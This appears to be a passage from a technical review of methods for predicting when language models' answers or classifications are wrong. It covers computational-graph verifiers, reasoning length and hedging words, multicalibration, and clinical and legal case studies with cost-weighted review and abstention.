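Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, predict whether a reasoning step is correct from how the model computed it. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they replaced one component of every layer with a transcoder, which is trained to give nearly the same output using a small number of active features that people can often interpret. For each step, they built a graph of how these features influenced one another and the next token. They then trained a classifier to predict correctness from properties of the graph, such as the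 number of active features, their strength and how densely they connect.

The classifier detected wrong steps with an AUROC of 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic, 0.76 on Boolean expressions and 0.70 on GSM8K. The best of ten simpler methods, including the model's own probability and probes on hidden states, reached 0.76, 0.59 and 0.63. The GSM8K result is too weak for a practical flag because catching 95% of wrong steps would mean also flagging 80% of right ones. The ordinary probes barely beat guessing, which fits the weak signal that Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in the same Llama model.

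The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.57 after training on arithmetic and 0.44, worse than guessing, after training on Boolean expressions. Training on all three tasks together brought the AUROC back up to 0.71, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it has examples of each.

The graphs can also help explain a mistake. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The researchers traced this to one feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero and reran the step, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. This repair and a second one are each single examples. The reported detection scores are for detecting incorrect steps in arithmetic and logic, not wrong final labels. The researchers also consider the method too computationally intensive for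 a practical verifier.

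## Predicting errors from the wording and length of the reasoning

A monitor can also look for features of the reasoning text that tend to accompany wrong answers, such as unusual length or frequent use of "maybe". It doesn't need a second answer or the true value of any step. The reasoning doesn't have to be faithful, because the monitor relies only on a statistical link between the text and the correctness of the answer. Someone has to measure that link on labelled examples, and the monitor fails if the link changes.

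### Word counts in explanations of classroom talk

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a classification task from education research. GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet read transcripts of mathematics lessons and looked for six "talk moves" in what teachers said, such as restating, in which the teacher repeats a student's words exactly, and pressing for reasoning, in which the teacher asks a student to explain an idea. The models produced 30,300 labels with short explanations. Trained mathematics educators had already labelled the same transcripts, so the researchers knew which of the models' labels were right.

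The error detector sees only the explanation, as a list of weighted word counts. In its basic form, the weight of a word is

weight = (times the word occurs in the explanation) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of explanations and n is the number that contain the word. A rare word such as "verbatim" therefore counts for more than "teacher". A random forest then predicts whether the label is right. It consists of 100 decision trees, each of which runs a series of tests on the weights and casts a vote.

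On 6,110 labels from lessons that were not used in its training, the detector had a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854 and an F1 score of 0.83. These figures and the published accuracy of 81.1% imply that about 54% of the labels belonged to the class that the scores describe. Putting every label in that class would give an F1 of 0.70. It is unclear which class this is, because in one place the paper describes recall as the share of wrong labels caught, and in another as the share of right labels kept. The table shows the results under both readings, in percent.

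| Class that the scores describe | Error rate without monitor | Coverage | Selective risk | Precision of flag | Recall of flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 46 | 57 | 19 | 82 | 76 |
| Wrong labels | 54 | 43 | 18 | 81 | 85 |

Under either interpretation, the detector cuts the error rate from about a half to just under a fifth. That could help a researcher who wants cleaner data from thousands of transcripts. If avoiding one error is worth more than about five reviews, reviewing every label is still the better choice.

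When the model labels a teacher's words as restating, the detector treats "verbatim" and "repeats" in the explanation as signs that the label is right, and "clarify" and "rephrase" as signs that it is wrong. A teacher who rephrases a student's words is not restating them, so an explanation that mentions rephrasing contradicts its own label. The detector learned to detect this contradiction without being given a definition of restating.

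The detector may also have learned to rely on which move the model assigned, which is less useful. The explanation usually reveals the move, and models label some moves more accurately than others, so a detector could score well overall by accepting labels for some moves and flagging labels for others. Ahtisham and colleagues did not report how well a rule based on the move alone would do, but they trained a separate detector for each move, which removes this shortcut. F1 was 0.86 for pressing for accuracy and 0.78 for restating, but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning. For getting students to relate to one another's ideas, it was 0.46, up from 0.15 with the general detector.

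F1 also varied by model, with scores above 0.85 for labels from o3 and GPT-5 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Part of this gap may come from differences in how often each model is right, since F1 depends on that as well as on the detector. The study did not compare the detector with the models' own probabilities.

### Hedging, causal words and length in the classroom study

In a separate analysis, Ahtisham and colleagues counted words by psychological category. They report that explanations of wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on hedging words such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". The detector may have made little use of the hedging words, because the researchers removed common English words before training it, and standard lists of such words often include "might" and "could".

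Causal words such as "because" were more frequent in explanations of right labels (0.18 per 100 words) than in explanations of wrong ones (0.12). The difference is statistically significant but of little use for flagging a single label. At 22 words per explanation, these rates amount to one causal word in every 25 explanations of right labels and one in every 38 of wrong ones. The frequency of contrasting words such as "but" and "however" did not differ significantly.

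Counting hedging words also doesn't separate the model's doubt about its label from doubt in the lesson it describes. The paper's example of a hedged explanation describes a teacher rephrasing a student's question about whether a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the lesson, and the model expresses no doubt about its label. The same explanation contains "because", although the label is wrong.

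For most moves, explanations of wrong labels were longer than explanations of right ones. The exception was getting students to relate to one another's ideas, where a proper explanation has to mention the teacher and two students. For that move, explanations of right labels were longer, with a median of about 22 words, so a rule that flags long explanations would tend to flag right labels instead of wrong ones.

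The detector also cannot catch talk moves that the model overlooked, only those it wrongly reported, because the prompt asked for an explanation only when the model found a move. Overlooked moves are common. *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025) tested the same four models on the same classroom data, also without examples in the prompt, and found recall of 0.59 to 0.66 and precision of 0.44 to 0.50. Asking for an explanation of every label, including "no move", would give a detector text to check for overlooked moves as well.

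### Multicalibration

A monitor can use the text of the reasoning to correct an existing confidence score, instead of predicting errors from the text alone. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) does this for Qwen3-8B. One example uses computer-security questions from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. It covers the answers whose confidence was between 70% and 80% after a correction that made the scores accurate on average for each topic. The number of answers in the first row is calculated from the published percentages.

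| Reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighed several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

The confidence looks accurate across all 87 answers only because it is much too high for one group and too low for the other. Flagging the 34 answers in the first row would catch 17 of the 22 errors, and the error rate would be 9% among the remaining answers, compared with 25% overall, but half of the flagged answers would be right. Fedorova and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, and the numbers are small, so other topics may show a smaller gap.

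Multicalibration requires confidence to match accuracy within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Let f(x) be the predicted probability that answer x is right, and let u be the actual share of right answers among those in group g with score v. The calibration error of the group is

K(f, g) = Σ P(f(x) = v | x in g) · (v − u)²

where the sum runs over all score values v. The predictor is multicalibrated to within α if

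K(f, g) ≤ α / P(g)

for every group, where P(g) is the share of cases in the group. Small groups may therefore have larger errors.

To reach this state, the method goes through every combination of group and score value and calculates

P(f(x) = v and x in g) · (v − u)²

It takes the combination with the largest result, replaces the score v with u for those cases, and starts again with the new scores. It stops when every group meets the condition.

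Each correction also lowers the Brier score, the average squared error of the confidence. Answers that share a confidence v and are right with frequency u have a Brier score of (v − u)² + u(1 − u). Replacing v with u removes the first term. In the computer-security example, lowering the first group's confidence to 50.0% and raising the second's to 90.6% would reduce the Brier score of the 87 answers from about 0.19 to 0.15. The gain would probably be smaller on new questions, because u would be estimated from other answers.

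To form the reasoning groups, Fedorova and colleagues had another model, Gemma4-31B, answer ten yes-or-no questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, retracts an earlier claim or checks a step by a second method. The starting confidence was the probability Qwen3-8B gave to "true" when judging its own answer, as in Phalod's tests. The table gives Brier scores on held-out questions. The first row is calculated from the model's accuracy on each set.

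| Predictor | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Self-check, uncorrected | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Self-check, corrected without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Corrected by topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Corrected by reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Corrected by both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

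Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. On three of the four sets, the reasoning groups alone did almost as well as both together. On the fourth, PopQA, they did worse than the topic groups. PopQA consists of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects, and Qwen3-8B got only 21% of them right. For these questions, the topic seems to have been a better guide to whether the model knew the answer than the model's reasoning was.

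On MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the starting score in the first row, the self-check corrected without groups, was barely better than giving every answer the same probability, so the reasoning groups had plenty of room to improve it. Fedorova and colleagues did not test whether the groups would improve a stronger score as much, such as the share of votes among repeated samples.

The paper proves that the reasoning groups can help only if they reveal errors that the topic groups leave uncorrected. It also gives an example in which they reveal such errors but don't help. Because the method makes the largest available correction at each step, an extra group can lead it to a worse final predictor.

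Much of the benefit doesn't require a second model. The researchers also formed groups from the length of the chain and the frequency of three kinds of phrases, such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think". On MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, combining these measures with topics gave about 60% of the improvement that the ten questions gave, but only a fifth of it on PopQA.

The gains were smaller when Qwen3-8B had to classify responses as safe or unsafe. Adding the ten questions to the topic groups lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions written for this task lowered it to 0.102. One was whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm. However, the calibration error of the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106.

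### Trace length

The simplest feature of a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is its length. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) tested length on six reasoning models and ten datasets. On average, its AUROC was within two or three points of that of the model's stated confidence. Adding the two signals, rescaled to match, worked better than either alone in 110 of 120 comparisons involving the larger models.

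They also counted forking tokens, the words at which the model is least certain how to continue. These include "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". The table gives AUROC for OpenThinker2-32B.

| Dataset | Trace length | Forking tokens | Probability of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.844 |
| MedQA | 0.795 | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| MedMCQA | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.683 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.616 | 0.628 | 0.625 |
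| Average of ten datasets | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.744 |

On average, the model's own probability predicts errors slightly better than the length of its reasoning does. Length is mainly useful when a provider doesn't release probabilities, since anyone who can see the reasoning can measure its length.

Devic and colleagues found that length became a useful signal only after a model was trained to reason. Althoubi (2026) disagrees in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four others. Gemma-3-27B, which was not trained to reason, had the highest figure. Althoubi attributes the conflict to the type of answer. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics with open answers and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where output length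 varies less. Classification is closer to multiple choice, so the lower range is the better guide to how well length predicts classification errors.

Lucky guesses also limit what any signal can achieve when there are few labels. Suppose a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a share

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

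of the answers. No signal from the model can separate its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones, so the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + (1 − K)c / (2a)

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions correctly, which gives a ceiling of about 0.73. For a two-label task with 80% accuracy, the ceiling is 0.875. Real models also make confident mistakes, so the formula is only a rough guide.

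### Error or difficulty

Hard questions need more steps and produce more mistakes, so the length of the reasoning might predict errors simply because it reflects difficulty. In that case, length would still help a monitor pick out the hard questions in a mixed set. But it would not distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question, and it would flag a strong model's right answers to hard questions.

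Devic and colleagues grouped 10,000 mathematics problems by difficulty, as rated by GPT-4o. Right answers had longer reasoning traces on harder problems, so length partly measures difficulty. Length also separated right from wrong answers better than chance within each group, so it seems to measure something else too. This test is approximate because problems that GPT-4o rates as equally hard may not be equally hard for the model that solves them.

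Longer reasoning contains more hedging words, so counting them partly measures length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of hedges predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. Once he removed the part that length could predict, this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Much of the raw count's apparent signal therefore came from length, although hedges per word still had an AUROC of 0.611.

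*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for trace length, the model and the individual problem, which largely removes differences in difficulty. On one set of puzzles, traces with wrong answers contained 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters than traces with correct answers (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69). On a second task, the estimate was also positive but too uncertain to rule out no difference. Hedging therefore seems to help somewhat in predicting errors, beyond what difficulty explains, at least on some tasks.

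If these signals could distinguish right attempts from wrong ones, weighting by them should also improve a vote among several attempts at the same question. Althoubi weighted votes among eight samples by signals that included length and hedging. After correction for the number of tests, the weighted vote was not significantly better than an unweighted one in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. The test is demanding because the weights changed the winning answer only 1.5% of the time. When they did, the new answer was right in 56.3% of cases.

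Length and hedging are both weak signs of error when questions are far too hard for the model. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Omni-MATH, where the models were right about 70% of the time, accuracy fell by 6.2 points for every extra 1,000 words from DeepSeek-R1 and by 3 points for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, where they were right about 9% of the time, accuracy did not visibly vary with length. The correlation between accuracy and the share of hedged sentences was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude on Omni-MATH, and −0.10 and −0.04 on the harder test. Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than 6% of the variation in correctness. Individual words such as "guess" and "stuck" were better signs of a wrong answer.

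### Changes of model, prompt, training or topic

Models differ in how much they write, so a length limit of, say, 2,000 words could flag most of one model's answers and almost none of another's. *U-Space* (2026) pooled three models on four benchmarks and found that the median reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones. The lengths for right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily, and on TriviaQA the models' different typical lengths produced a second peak in the distribution of lengths. *SELFDOUBT*, which measures whether a model offsets its expressed doubts with explicit checks, also describes trace length and stated confidence as inconsistent across models.

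The relationship between trace length and errors can also reverse. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), longer traces were associated with slightly better results for most models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter. The correlations were weak, but a monitor that flagged long traces would have withheld some of the better answers.

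A user can change the length of a model's reasoning without changing the model. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that prompts and trained settings can shorten reasoning, and that a shorter trace may show only that the model stopped sooner. Anyone who lowers a model's reasoning effort would need to reset the length threshold. Similarly, an instruction to sound confident could remove hedges without correcting the errors.

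Training also affects how well length and stated confidence predict errors. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides each response's contribution by its length, which softens the penalty for long wrong answers and could teach a model to write more when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and with a variant that omits this division. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with the variant, so the signal doesn't depend on the division. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.618 to 0.559 with GRPO and to 0.569 with the variant. A monitor that combined the two signals with fixed weights would have needed new weights after either kind of training.

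Length loses more of its predictive power than most other signals when the subject changes. Althoubi fitted signals on MATH-500 and applied them to four other benchmarks. The AUROC of length fell for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. A combination of six signals, including length and hedging, beat agreement among samples on the benchmark used for fitting but not on the others. When the model changed, predicted probabilities became less reliable to a greater extent than rankings did. Olmo-3's calibration error was 0.097 with a predictor fitted on its own answers and 0.343 with one fitted on Gemma-3's.

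A threshold on hedging has the same problem. In Vanhoyweghen and colleagues' tests, the median share of hedged sentences was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam. A threshold of 15% would flag fewer than half of the Omni-MATH traces and more than half of those from Humanity's Last Exam.

Predictors transfer better between benchmarks when they use questions about how the model reasoned than when they use topic categories. Fedorova and colleagues fitted predictors for Qwen3-8B on one benchmark and used them unchanged on the others. The reasoning groups gave a lower Brier score than the topic groups in all twelve transfers. The table shows the scores with reasoning groups alone, and the last row again shows the score from giving every answer the same probability, equal to the model's accuracy on the benchmark.

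| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.113 | 0.147 | 0.184 | 0.245 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.118 | 0.141 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| TriviaQA | 0.128 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.159 |
| PopQA | 0.240 | 0.323 | 0.208 | 0.125 |
| Same probability for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |

Predictors transfer well among MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, where the model is right 62% to 83% of the time. Four of the six transfers to or from PopQA do worse than assigning the same fixed probability to every answer. A predictor fitted on a benchmark where most answers are wrong gives too little confidence to answers on an easier benchmark, and one fitted on an easy benchmark gives too much on a hard one. A few hundred labelled answers from the new setting would reveal such a shift in accuracy before anyone relied on the scores.

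## Medical, legal and other high-stakes classification

Suppose a model screens 1,000 patients, misses 10 who are ill and raises 40 false alarms. A monitor flags 100 cases, including 30 of the false alarms but only 2 of the misses. The error rate is 5% across all 1,000 cases and 2% among the 900 unflagged ones. But if a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss is 50 times as harmful, the total harm from errors is 540 across all cases and still 410 among the unflagged ones.

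This monitor mostly catches the less serious errors. A second monitor might flag only patients the model called healthy, and find 6 misses among 100 flagged patients. The last column adds the reviews, with each review weighted the same as a false alarm.

| | Misses left | False alarms left | Error rate | Cost of errors | Cost with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10 | 40 | 5.0% | 540 | 540 |
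| First monitor | 8 | 10 | 2.0% | 410 | 510 |
| Second monitor | 4 | 40 | 4.9% | 240 | 340 |

The second monitor is far more useful than the first, even though it hardly changes the error rate and its precision is 6%, compared with 32% for the first.

When some errors are worse than others, the single threshold of Chow's rule becomes one threshold per label. Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 50, while a false alarm and a review each have a loss of 1. If a patient is ill with probability p, the expected loss is 50p for releasing the label "healthy" and 1 − p for releasing "ill". A "healthy" label therefore needs review whenever p is above 2%, and an "ill" label never does.

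The direction of a disagreement therefore matters too. If the direct and reasoned answers to a screening question differ, one of them is "ill". Releasing that answer leads at worst to a false alarm, which is no more burdensome than a review. Always releasing the reasoned answer would mean sending some of these patients home as healthy.

### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

On many clinical tasks, language models are less accurate when they reason before answering. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did the tasks under two prompts, one for the answer alone and one for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. With reasoning, 82 models (86.3%) had a lower average score. GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 and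 DeepSeek-R1 from 44.2 to 42.1. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. Weaker models generally lost more than stronger ones.

These averages combine classification accuracy with F1 for information extraction and word overlap for summaries and written answers, so they don't isolate the effect on classification. Some of the loss may also come from badly formatted output. One analysis included only models that gave valid responses more than 90% of the time when they reasoned, which suggests that other models often gave invalid ones.

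The study's full results also include Qwen3 models with their built-in reasoning switched on or off. The models learned this reasoning in training and do it whether or not they are prompted for steps. Three of the scores in the first column are calculated from the published differences.

| Model | Off, answer only | Off, steps requested | On, answer only | On, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
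| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.2 | 36.9 | 40.9 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.3 | 32.8 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 40.1 |

Built-in reasoning raised all four models' scores when the prompt asked only for the answer. Asking for written steps lowered scores in seven of the eight comparisons. The headline result therefore applies to the prompt "think step by step" and doesn't show that reasoning in general harms clinical work.

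### Signs of trouble in clinical reasoning

Wu, Xie and colleagues then looked for features of the reasoning that went with lower scores. They sorted each model's cases into ten groups by reasoning length and compared scores with and without reasoning on the same cases. For GPT-4o, the loss from reasoning grew from roughly 5% in the shortest group to 15% in the longest, and for the medical model MeLLaMA-70B it grew from about 5% to 22%. Scores without reasoning also fell as length increased, but by much less, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. A long chain of reasoning is therefore a reason to doubt the answer given with reasoning more than the one given without it.

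The second feature was how closely the reasoning kept to the record. A program extracted the medical concepts in the record, Cₓ, and in the reasoning, Cᵣ, and the researchers calculated

overlap = |Cᵣ ∩ Cₓ| / |Cᵣ ∪ Cₓ|

coverage = |Cᵣ ∩ Cₓ| / |Cₓ|

If a record contains ten concepts, and the reasoning mentions six of them plus two that aren't in the record, overlap is 6/12 = 0.50 and coverage is 6/10 = 0.60. Higher values of both were associated with higher scores and a smaller loss from reasoning. A monitor could calculate either one without knowing the right answer. But a long, complicated record has more concepts to cover and may be harder anyway, so low coverage could partly reflect the difficulty of the case.

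Reasoning that ended in a wrong answer contained more measurements, units and abbreviations such as "plt" (platelet count), even after the researchers removed words that also appeared in the record. Reasoning that ended in a right answer contained more names of diseases and treatments. These words may be better for identifying hard types of task than for identifying wrong answers within a task.

Finally, OpenAI's o3 looked for three types of error in reasoning about mortality and diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of cases with each.

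| Type of error | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | MeLLaMA-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | 7.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 27.5 |
| Omitted fact | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 87.8 |
| Incomplete reasoning | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 96.8 |

One recurring mistake was treating a condition from the patient's history as current. In a sample of 200, a clinical expert confirmed at least 97% of the errors of each type that o3 had reported. This gives little indication of how many errors o3 missed. The study also doesn't link these errors to wrong final answers, so we can't use it to calculate how well the errors would flag unreliable predictions.

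### Choosing an answer in clinical tasks

Wu, Xie and colleagues compared average scores and did not report how often the two answers to a case differed, or which was right when they did. The averages are still a reason not to release the reasoned answer by default. Suppose GPT-4o's 3.5-point loss from reasoning applied to a two-label task. If the answers differed in 10% of cases, the direct answer would be right in 68% of those cases. If they differed in 30%, it would be right in only 56%, and withholding both answers would often be better.

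Newer models may be more accurate with reasoning than without it. *WearableQA* (2026), a test on data from wearable health devices, found that reasoning improved most models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained up to 27 points on questions about a single signal and up to 14 on questions that combine signals, while open models gained only 2 to 3 points on average. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), extended thinking raised accuracy on health-record questions by 9.1 points. This gain was only two more correct answers, with three fewer hallucinations but two more omissions.

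Small models can still do worse when they write out their reasoning. *EarlyDx* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to predict diagnoses from emergency records, either directly or with a written rationale. With only the information available at admission, the direct version had an F1 of 0.434 and the version with rationales had 0.287. Another model had written the training rationales with access to the correct diagnosis, which may have taught the small model to justify a diagnosis more than to work one out.

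A hospital would therefore need a few hundred labelled cases of its own to decide which answer, if either, to release when the two differ.

### Triage, diagnosis and coding

No published study appears to have tested direct-reasoned agreement (whether a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning) case by case in clinical triage or medical coding. The largest recent comparison, *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers both tasks but excludes reasoning. It tested 23 models on 8,742 cases from 15 medical datasets. Some were ordinary language models, and others were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. No model got more than 57.5% right on triage and related decisions about where to seek care.

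Their tests of question format are useful for designing a fair agreement monitor. For Gemma4-31B, relabelling the options changed 3.5% of answers, reordering them changed 6.3%, and asking about each option separately changed 12.4%. Two direct answers can therefore differ fairly often because of format alone. If the reasoned prompt also changes the layout of the options, some disagreements will come from the layout.

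*ConfTriage* (2026) withholds cases based on the language model's confidence rather than a check of an intermediate step. The model reads a description of a lung nodule and judges whether it is malignant. If its confidence is low, a specialist image model classifies the nodule instead. The language model classified 76.5% of cases alone, and the combined system had an F1 of 0.882.

A correct label doesn't always justify releasing a prediction. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a clinician reviewed one case in which the model's advice matched the official triage label, but judged that the decision should have waited because the illness needed time to become apparent. A monitor scored only against official labels would get no credit for flagging this case.

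*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a test that could be adapted for monitoring. Six models answered 150 medical exam questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Removing a concept changed 21.2% of right answers and 39.8% of wrong ones.

Bolla and colleagues read this as a warning about explanations, because most of the concepts a model named did not affect its answer. They also found that models with more consistent answers seemed less faithful to their stated reasons, and concluded that consistency is misleading. But an unstable answer may change whenever the model is queried again, whatever the researchers remove, so some of the apparent faithfulness may be instability.

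The pattern is mildly encouraging for a monitor. The study has 716 right answers and 184 wrong ones, an error rate of about 20%. If a monitor flagged each answer that changed after the removal of one randomly chosen concept, about 33% of the flagged answers would be wrong, and it would catch 40% of the errors.

Checking only a model's diagnosis can miss errors in its choice of treatment. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, examined DeepSeek-R1's seven errors on 100 exam questions. In one, the model correctly identified that a blood clot had cut off circulation to a limb, but it chose surgery and skipped the immediate next step, the blood thinner heparin. The researchers also suggest treating responses under 5,000 characters as more trustworthy, but seven errors are too few to set a threshold.

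### When models withhold answers themselves

A user could also tell the model what errors cost and let it decide when to refuse. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with four options. A right answer earned a reward R, a wrong one incurred a penalty L, and a refusal scored zero. Answering is worthwhile if the probability of being right is above

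L / (R + L)

With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, the model should answer only if it is at least 89% sure. With a reward of 8 and a penalty of 1, the threshold is 11%, and even a random guess is worthwhile.

Six models adapted poorly to the stakes. In one test on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the best choice was always to refuse, but the models did so only 6% to 42% of the time. Given a plain gamble at the same stakes instead, they refused 93% to 99% of the time, so they could apply the rule on its own but usually failed to apply it while answering a question.

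Splitting the work into three calls helped. The first call answered the question, the second estimated confidence, and the third weighed reward against penalty. The table gives the six models' average scores (1 is perfect) with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8.

| Method | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not told the stakes | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Model told the stakes | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
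| Three separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |
| Refuse every question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with three calls, the average model did no better than a system that refuses everything, though the strongest models did better. GPT-4o, for example, scored 0.48 on MedQA. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also improved with separate calls on GPQA but stayed below zero, at −0.52 and −0.23. When guessing was worthwhile, giving models the option to refuse lowered their average score.

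The questions these models refused had answers, but in practice the information needed for an answer may be missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, when the dog's weight isn't given. The main measure was the share of these questions for which the model declined to give a definite answer.

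Two models trained to reason declined to answer 24% less often, on average, than the versions without that training. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it became more accurate on answerable mathematics questions but declined just as often or less often. Models sometimes invented information that a question left out. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, hardly any model declined when it should have.

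The reasoning often expressed doubt even when the final answer did not, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch cases that one reading only the answer would miss. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubt in the reasoning as declining to answer, precision fell, especially for s1.1, which has learned to produce long stretches of self-questioning.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with six pairs of models. They told every model that information might be missing and to decline if it was. The instruction-tuned versions did better at declining than at answering. This result came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning versions did worse at declining than at answering, and worse at declining than human volunteers.

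A remark identifying what was missing usually appeared within about the first quarter of the reasoning models' chains, but the reasoning continued past it. Training that penalized this further reasoning improved the models' rate of declining to answer by 14.7% on average and shortened their chains by 44%. A monitor could use the same remark as a flag without retraining the model, though the study didn't test this.

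When a case is missing a fact needed to classify it, comparing an instruction-tuned model with its reasoning version could be a useful check, since one may decline to answer where the other doesn't. Comparing several answers produced with reasoning may be less useful, because they could all rely on a made-up fact.

### Citing legal authority

By October 2026, a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) studied this kind of error by testing both abstention and agreement on CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to choose that case's holding (the court's legal conclusion) from five candidates.

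Demir added the option "none of these" and, in 1,670 of 5,314 questions, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case. Six language models still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, the most cautious of four decision models, chose one in 30%, but it also declined 26% of the questions that included the right holding. In one example, all six language models chose the replacement, so their agreement would have given false reassurance.

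The main combined system accepts an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if the decision model pplx-decider chooses the same option. The table gives results, in percent, on the 3,720 questions that Demir did not use to choose thresholds.

| System | Correct | Wrong citation | Needless review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash alone | 78.5 | 18.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemini with the agreement check | 78.0 | 9.4 | 12.7 |

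The check halves wrong citations and adds about 1% to the computation. It is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless review, which is surely true in court. If a wrong citation is 10 times as bad, the best system for most pairs of models sends more than half the questions to a person and reduces wrong citations to about 2%.

The table understates the lawyer's work because Demir counts a review as needless only if the right holding was available. When the two models disagree on a question with no right holding, a lawyer still has to review it, but the result counts as correct. Based on the published rates, roughly 35% to 41% of questions end without a citation under the agreement check, compared with 23% for Gemini alone. Among the citations the system releases, the error rate falls from about 24% to about 15%.

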